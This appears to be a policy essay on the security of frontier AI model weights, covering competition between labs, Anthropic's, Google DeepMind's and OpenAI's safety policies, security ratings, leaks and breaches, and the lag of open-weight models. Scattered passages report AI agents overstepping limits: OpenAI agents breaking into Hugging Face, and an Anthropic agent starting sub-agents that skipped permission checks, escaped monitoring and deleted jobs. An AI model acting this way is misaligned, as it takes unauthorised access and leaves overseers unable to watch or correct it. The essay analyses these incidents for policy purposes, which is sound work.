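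The payoffs include only the labs' own interests. If both labs would be satisfied with protection against criminals, an agreement between them could end the race and still leave the public exposed to theft by states. Assurance can fix the part of the security shortfall that comes from competition, but not the part that comes from labs' disregard for harm to outsiders.

### What security costs in delay

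Whether a real lab faces the 9 or the 7 depends heavily on how much security slows it down. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper, thinks this delay is a larger burden than spending on staff and equipment, and his *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) explains where it comes from. If fewer employees can reach the weights, some will find it harder to contribute. If a company splits up information about its models and methods, fewer people look at each research problem. Strict rules may also annoy researchers enough that they leave for a competitor.

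In early 2025 Brundage judged that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that worked at half speed for six months would lose three months, which could be its whole lead. He gives a 50% slowdown as an example of what no company would accept, though he thinks most individual security measures would slow a company much less. Companies therefore tighten security a little at a time, doing as much as they think they can without falling too far behind. He expected this not to be enough to stop sophisticated state attackers.

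Brundage points out that if the public never learns of a breach, the company may lose neither money nor reputation, even though its users and national security suffer. Companies therefore have less reason to improve their security than they would if every breach became public.

Brundage proposes making security less burdensome. Like RAND, he thinks a company can severely restrict access to the weights and still let people work. Some security tools have even made work easier, such as single sign-on, which lets employees reach many systems with one login. He wants governments to support research on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing, and to fund freely available designs for secure access to models. In the payoff table, reducing the burden of security would bring the 9 closer to 7, but a company still would not know what its rivals were doing.

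By August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had found that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. That month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption of weights, and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

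Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It estimated that new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Most of these measures were meant to contain and watch the models, so the figures do not measure the burden of weight security alone.

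The episode supports both sides of the argument. Tighter security slowed OpenAI, a leading developer, as the race model assumes, but the company accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It had a strong reason of its own to act, because the Hugging Face break-in was public and embarrassing. A company whose weaknesses nobody has noticed has less reason to accept a delay.

### Anthropic's changing commitments

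Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. The company promised stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), as models became more capable. In May 2025 it put ASL-3 into effect for models that might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. On weapons, Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Anthropic also argued that few employees could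 steal the weights. For models that could automate some AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves, which does not require theft.

None of these reasons involves competitors, and all of them would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. The timing could mean that the company lowered a standard it would soon have to meet, or only that it examined the details closely once it had to apply them. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates, so the change also made it harder to equate ASL-3 with SL3.

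Anthropic cited competition in February 2026 when it changed SL4 from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. It described a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from restraint but no one can achieve much by showing it alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

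In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was acting on a forecast and did not claim that it had already lost ground because of its security.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in a post announcing the revision. It wrote that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act, and that the political climate was hostile to regulation. It also feared that the highest levels of security might be impossible without collective action, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach. A company with no competitors would face that last obstacle too.

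The earlier policies were also conditional. As GovAI explains, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second allowed it to do so if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The main change in 2026 was that Anthropic now promises a lower level of protection that it will raise if others do more, instead of a high level that it might lower if others did less. Either rule can lead to good security when companies can see what their rivals are doing, but when they cannot, the new rule leaves security at the lower level.

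GovAI also points out that under the old approach, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. A binding standard that used the same kind of threshold would give developers the same incentive unless someone else decided when a model had reached it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The common regime described in Anthropic's July 2026 policy would raise the 8 in the payoff table, because members would not have to guard their weights against one another. Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

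The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research is accelerating dramatically and automation is a likely cause. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It would delay development as long as necessary, provided it kept a significant lead. Similarly, in the race model, a team that is far enough ahead can choose full safety.

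The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall protection, and would again delay its own work if necessary. A lab should behave this way in the version of the game with the 7, where being secure is its best choice if every other lab is secure.

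The third does not depend on extreme capabilities. If a competitor has clearly adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay a model to do so.

These commitments do not cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one has weak or unverifiable security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but does not promise to. It also expects that it often will not know which situation it is in. A single competitor that refuses inspection could therefore prevent the second commitment from taking effect. If every company adopted the same rule, all of them might wait for evidence that none had supplied. A regulator with the power to inspect could gather that evidence, and so could a private auditor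 if every developer agreed to admit one.

### Google DeepMind's three versions

Google DeepMind also said, in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* from February 2025, that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Its main reason was that some measures do little for society unless they are widespread, whereas Anthropic's main worry in 2026 was that a careful company would fall behind.

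The difference affects the choice of remedy. Cheaper security would help a company that fears falling behind, but it would do less for one that considers its own precautions futile, because they would remain futile until every rival took them too.

Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, omits the "may depend" wording. The omission makes the commitment look firmer, but version 3.0 also allows Google DeepMind to judge its security adequate when it falls short of the recommended level, provided it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities.

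The company also changed an exception to its recommended security levels. Version 2.0 let it lower the level for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 drops the condition about severe risks and requires only that comparable public models have weaker security.

A rule like Google DeepMind's can keep a group of developers at whatever security level it has already reached. Suppose three developers agree that their models need SL4, but all three have only SL2. Under the rule, each could call its security adequate by pointing to the other two. If one moved up to SL4, the others could no longer claim to match the best-protected model, but they could still claim to match each other.

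Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps the matching rule but raises the recommended level for dangerous misuse from SL2 to "Security Level 2+". The additions could include dedicated teams to detect insider threats, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and simulations of attacks by well-resourced adversaries. The company still recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

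Cost has influenced these choices. Google DeepMind keeps its recommendation for hacking abilities below the higher levels partly because of their "costs to innovation", and partly because society may be able to adapt if such models are stolen. It recommends SL4 for automated AI research despite these costs, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. The company warns that all its recommendations will be effective only if everyone applies them, but it repeats this condition in the recommendation itself only for SL4, which is also the most expensive.

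### OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement requires security practices such as layered defences, strict access limits and regular independent audits. For a Critical model, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

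OpenAI does not specify a RAND level or the class of attacker that these practices should stop. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that nobody can judge a company's security level from principles so general. OpenAI added some detail in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework says that OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights and requires several people to approve access to them. It still gives no RAND level, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI's commitments are stronger or weaker than Google DeepMind's.

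Like its two rivals, OpenAI has a rule about less careful competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

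These conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's matching rule, but they still allow one company's lax security to lead another to weaken its own. Suppose OpenAI protects a model at a level equivalent to SL3 and a rival releases an equally dangerous one protected only at SL1. OpenAI could drop to SL2 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because thieves would already have an easier target. By contrast, Anthropic's promise to copy cheap improvements ties its security to that of the most careful competitor.

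The other large American developers made less detailed commitments in their 2025 policies. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February, called for protecting its most dangerous models against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which makes security subject to business needs. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published the same month, relied on the security of Amazon's own cloud service. In August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* stated that the company's security was enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is a protection target in the sense used earlier, but it does not cover theft by states.

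The table compares the main commitments of the three companies that have published the most detail.

| Date | Policy | Weight security | Effect of other developers' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | SL2 for misuse, SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Adoption "may depend" on others |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2 | List of practices for High models, no RAND level | May reduce safeguards if a rival lacks them, under conditions |
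| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3, now excluding all sophisticated insiders | May reduce safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Same levels as in version 2.0 | Matching similar models can count as adequate |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Keeps ASL-3, and SL4 becomes a recommendation for the industry | Stronger measures depend on competitors or on a clear lead |
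| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | SL2+ for misuse, SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Matching rule remains |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Keeps ASL-3, recommends roughly SL4 at two thresholds | Three commitments that depend on competitors |

### Evidence of a race to the top

Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. If that happened reliably, premise 3 would be weaker, because competition would improve security.

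Policies did spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks three and eight months after Anthropic's, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. OpenAI's framework is direct evidence of copying, since OpenAI notes in it that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Pressure from governments also contributed to the spread, along with rivalry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and Meta's and Amazon's appeared around the time of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

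According to Anthropic, the company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against misuse as well as weight security, alone and "at reasonable costs". It has kept them since. This is a counterexample to the claim that no company will pay for protection unless its rivals do. It also suggests that a mandate at about this level would add little cost for the leading companies, although a smaller developer might find the same measures much harder to afford.

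Some revisions have tightened security. Google DeepMind raised its recommendation for misuse less than two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. GovAI had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but this first response strengthened one. GovAI also thinks Anthropic's promise to match inexpensive improvements supports a race to the top.

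Companies have copied policies and adopted or raised the less expensive levels of security, but none of these policies contains an unconditional promise to reach SL4. Competition may therefore encourage security measures that are cheap and visible while discouraging expensive ones. If so, the case for a mandate is stronger at high security levels than at low ones.

### What the wording can show about motives

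The race model predicts this pattern, but cost alone could produce it. A company without rivals would also hesitate to pay for SL4, especially if it ignored the harm to outsiders. Evidence specific to a race would be a company that wanted strong security but gave it up because a competitor was lax. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision comes closest to this, though the revision concerned standards the company had not yet had to meet.

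Stated reasons are also unreliable evidence, because companies choose them to suit an audience. A company that wants to spend less can blame its rivals, and one that wants regulation can describe a collective action problem to strengthen its case. A company that lowers a standard for commercial reasons has an incentive to attribute the change to a better understanding of the threat. Anthropic's May 2025 revision would be worded much the same whether or not competition had influenced it.

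A change in policy also does not necessarily mean a change in practice. A company can strengthen its defences without mentioning it, or leave a strong promise in its policy without fulfilling it, and only measuring its actual security can distinguish the two.

A company's behaviour as its competitive position changes would be better evidence of its motives. Anthropic has made such a test possible by promising to delay its work for safety if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model. If it gained that lead and moved to SL4, this would suggest that fear of competitors had been holding it back. If it still did not improve its security, cost or technical difficulty would be the better explanation, and a rule binding its competitors would not be enough to change its behaviour.

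## Measured security and known breaches at frontier developers

Evidence about developers' actual defences comes from outside ratings, companies' self-reports, and publicly known breaches. The weakest-link argument also depends on how much those defences differ between developers, which is harder to find out.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders.

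Brianna Rosen, who has examined the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic and used to work at the National Security Council, told the newspaper that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered that well below what it would take to stop a country like China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, the drawback Brundage expects to matter most to companies. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

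Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security. She said they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". She was calling for regulation, though not necessarily for a single standard that applies to every developer.

The ratings are hard to check. They reached the public through anonymous sources, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, but it could bias a rating in either direction, because an outside reviewer may miss defences that the company keeps secret or gaps that only its staff know about.

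Other outsiders have reached similar estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and found very poor protection against espionage at some of the top labs. These sources may all rely on the same public documents and the same conversations with staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

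### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic has published more about its weaknesses than companies usually do. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has an appendix on weight security, which the security blog ai.rud.is summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It places sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use new chains of zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed to stop such attackers. According to Faisal, the company also said that it was investing heavily to meet that standard.

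This largely settles one part of the dispute over RAND's assessment. If Anthropic does not try to stop the most capable state hackers, an outsider can conclude that such hackers are a threat without access to the company's systems. Whether the company reaches SL3 is still disputed. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, so a company could meet it in full and still fall just below SL3.

Anthropic's statement about other developers is weaker evidence than its statement about itself. Anthropic has no right to inspect its rivals and has an interest in not appearing worse than them. However, none of the rival policies described earlier unconditionally promises SL4, which fits with Anthropic's statement.

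According to ai.rud.is, the appendix lists ten security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a rule that only approved programs can run, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. A thief could copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which gives the company more time to notice.

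Some of these controls go beyond SL3. As attacksurfaceai notes, RAND lists the restriction to approved programs as an SL4 measure. The limits on outgoing data are a step towards another SL4 measure, but Anthropic enforced them through network settings, while RAND's version requires hardware. A company can therefore have some SL4 measures and still fail to reach SL3 because it doesn't meet one of SL3's other requirements.

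Readers of the public version cannot fully judge the ten controls. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, redacted the caveats and did not identify which six. Withholding these details protects the company from thieves who read its reports, but it also means that only someone with privileged access, such as a regulator or a trusted auditor, could tell how serious the exceptions are.

Anthropic expects securing model weights to become harder for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models, and the attackers who use them, are improving faster than defences. And as companies verify customers more strictly and make it harder to copy a model through its outputs, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

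If a developer keeps copies of its weights with several cloud providers, the least secure provider may be the easiest target. A standard that covered only the developer's own offices and staff would leave out that provider.

### A stronger model under the same protection

The same report disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then the company's most capable released model. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had no plans to offer it outside Anthropic.

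The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions, even though the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. An outsider can pay to use a released model or try to get an account under a false name. Neither is possible with a model that has no customers, so anyone who wants that model has more reason to steal it.

An internal model should also be easier to isolate because it has no customers who need online access, which was RAND's main reason for not keeping weights offline. Isolation would still hinder Anthropic's own researchers, who need access, but they are a smaller group of users.

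Attacksurfaceai argues that companies should improve security for their internal models first. These include unreleased models, versions stripped of safeguards for testing, and versions trained to misbehave for research. The newsletter recommends that companies list all these models, screen them to identify the dangerous ones, and protect those well enough to stop at least the fourth of RAND's five classes of attacker. On this view, a binding standard should apply to a model from the moment the developer has it.

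### Weights that have leaked

In February 2023, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers, who had to apply for the weights. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Nobody needed to break into Meta to get the weights. The company had already sent them to many people outside its control, and its only protection was their agreement not to share them.

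In January 2024, a compressed copy of one of the French developer Mistral's models appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Neither of these cases contradicts that finding, if theft means taking files the company was trying to keep to itself. Both companies had chosen to share the files, so the cases also show little about how well developers guard their most valuable models. They do show that once weights leave a developer's servers, the developer can no longer control who copies them. A standard would therefore have to cover customers and partners who hold their own copies.

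### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer involved trade secrets about chips and software, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. US prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 over more than 500 files, which described the designs of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

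According to prosecutors, he copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. During the period when he was uploading files, a Chinese company offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he founded his own AI company in China.

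The theft supports RAND's view that insiders are a serious threat, even at a company with large security teams. It is weaker evidence that Ding could have taken a frontier model in the same way. His documents were small enough to pass as ordinary work, while a weight file takes up terabytes and only some employees can reach it. Limits on outgoing data would not stop a thief like Ding, but they are much more useful against someone copying weights.

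### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and, as attacksurfaceai recounts, obtained private information about the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, reporting that the hacker had read employees' discussions but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described a break-in at OpenAI by three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, who used Anthropic's Claude. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the hack was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them. The case suggests that a team with few resources can get past the outer defences of a leading developer.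 It doesn't show that the same team could have stolen a model, because reaching the weights would normally mean defeating further controls.

Anthropic had several lapses in 2026. According to attacksurfaceai, a settings error in Anthropic's website software revealed information about the unreleased model Mythos Preview in March, and the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, later that month. In a more serious incident that came to light in April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and gave the contractors access to Mythos Preview for about two of them.

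The contractors could use Mythos Preview but did not have its weights. Anthropic cut off their access on the day it found out, whereas a thief with the weights could have kept running the model indefinitely. But while the key worked, the contractors could use the model without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so unauthorised access can do some of the same harm as theft for as long as it lasts.

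### Thefts that nobody detects or reports

The public learns of a theft only if it is noticed and then disclosed. Several of these cases came to light by chance or through people outside the company.

| Case | What outsiders obtained | Model weights? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA models | Yes | Copies appeared online |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed copy of an older model | Yes | A copy appeared online |
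| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on chips and supercomputers | No | Google reviewed Ding's activity in December 2023 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Employees' discussions of technology | No | The press reported it over a year later |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | No | An outsider tipped off the company |

Google had the records it needed to detect Ding's uploads but did not find the main series until more than seven months after it ended. Google searched his network history only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company.

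In other cases, there were no records to search. Ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and also escaped monitoring. Anthropic discovered them because one deleted many other jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm it without a monitoring record. An agent or a person quietly copying files would not have drawn attention in that way.

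Monitoring is also incomplete where it exists. For one broad category of internal traffic, Anthropic's automated monitor examined only 0.2% of the data. Such monitors look for misbehaviour by AI models and are separate from the controls on weights, so this figure is not the chance of detecting a weight theft. Other failures also lasted a long time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems partly to "a failure of operational security". According to thezvi, Anthropic found the first of these incidents only in a large review of past tests begun after the events at OpenAI.

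After OpenAI discovered a 2023 intrusion, The New York Times reported, executives told employees and the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. This fits Brundage's point that a breach may do a company little harm if nobody else hears of it.

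How much the absence of known thefts should reassure anyone depends on how often thefts are detected and disclosed, and nobody knows the real rates. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer begins with a 30% belief that someone has stolen a frontier model. If 90% of such thefts became public, hearing of none would reduce that belief to about 4%. If companies instead detected half of all thefts and disclosed 40% of those, only 20% would become public, and hearing of none would reduce the belief only to about 26%.

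The rates also depend on who the thief is. Someone who posts the weights online reveals the theft, whatever the victim does, and a criminal who sells copies may be found out too. An intelligence agency has strong reasons to use the model in secret. The lack of known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model to publish it, but poor evidence that no state has stolen one.

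A legal duty to report thefts would help with disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. In the example, a regulator that heard of every detected theft would lower its belief from 30% to about 18%. Lowering it much further would also require companies to detect more thefts, for example by keeping better logs.

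### Whether some developers lag behind

The reported ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same level, so they do not show which developer is least secure. Comparing the whole frontier would also require ratings for Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers, made by the same method and with similar access. Attacksurfaceai estimates SL3 for frontier companies as a group. The Effective Altruism Forum post gives a range of SL2 to SL3, so developers could differ by one level, which is enough for a crime syndicate to succeed at one and fail at another.

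Policies are a poor substitute for such ratings. Google DeepMind's recommended levels are minimums, so its actual defences may be stronger, and xAI's statement about stopping non-state attackers is its own judgement.

Counting incidents can also be misleading. Anthropic's list is long partly because the company published failures that, as thezvi notes, it did not have to disclose. A developer that reports nothing may have excellent security, or it may monitor poorly and disclose little of what it finds. Sometimes outsiders find a weakness without the company's help. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. That was a basic error, but one exposed database does not establish how well DeepSeek guards its weights.

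How much the missing information matters depends on the level of the proposed standard. For protection against criminals, the weakest-link argument applies only if at least one developer's security lags behind the others'. If every developer is already near SL3, a rule requiring SL3 would change little except to make that level harder to abandon. If one is at SL1 or SL2, the same rule could remove the easiest target with little burden on the others. The available evidence does not show which is the case.

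If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can stop the most capable state attackers, it matters less which company is least secure, because a determined state could probably steal weights from any of them. The case for requiring SL4 rests on weak security across the industry and does not depend on large differences between developers. If one developer reached SL4 and the others did not, the weakest-link problem would return, because a state could target the others instead.

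A regulator could measure how much security varies among developers by having the same specialists assess every developer, with full access to its systems. If it published only the number of companies at each security level, legislators would learn whether any company lags behind without thieves learning which one.

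## Open weights, distillation and leaked methods as substitutes for theft

Even if a law brought every covered developer up to the same level of security, someone who wanted a dangerous AI model might not need to steal one. They could download an open-weight model, train their own model on a better model's answers, learn a developer's methods from its staff, or turn to a developer in a country where the law does not apply. If any of these routes gave the same capability at the same time, a mandate would have costs and almost no benefit. The benefit depends on how far these substitutes lag behind the best closed models, and in which abilities.

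### The gap between open-weight and closed models

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model matched a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

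The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, so an average over several months is more informative than a single date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated one for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have a strictly higher estimated score. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

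These figures probably understate the gap. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

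In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo on 1 December, Ergo's performance relative to closed models varied widely by test. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Ergo solved 74.2% of tasks at the first attempt and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3%. On programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo solved 65.4% and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. On a set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 60.1%. Amazon designed the private tests and wants people to use Ergo, so any bias probably favours Ergo. Ergo still beat the previous generation of closed models on the private programming tasks, scoring 10 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 25 more than Opus 4.8.

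*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) points out that a single figure for the gap between open and closed models doesn't show which abilities it covers. For a security standard, the dangerous abilities matter most, and hacking is the one that testers have compared most closely. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes its tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models that were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

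*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put the model about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. In October, the model's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Results on individual tests vary widely around these averages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure at release, but it did badly in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%,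 against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

For some attackers, a free model is already good enough. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. Better security at closed developers would not stop attackers who need only this capability.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it requires only those outputs. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were distilling US frontier models, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

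Experiments suggest that distillation copies some abilities much better than others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated these models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had mostly learned its style. They closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks their training examples did not cover.

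DeepSeek had more success with a narrower skill. Its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) describes training a smaller model on examples produced with R1. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's examples, scored 47%. DeepSeek could use R1's full written reasoning, whereas closed developers often show customers only a summary. Both experiments also used much weaker models than today's, so they are only a rough guide to what a distiller could recover from a current one.

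Distillation is a slower and only partial substitute for theft. The distiller needs a capable model to start from, computing power for training and continued access to the target, which the developer can withhold or cut off. Someone with stolen weights can run the original at once, and can also distil it without depending on the developer for access.

### Methods that leak

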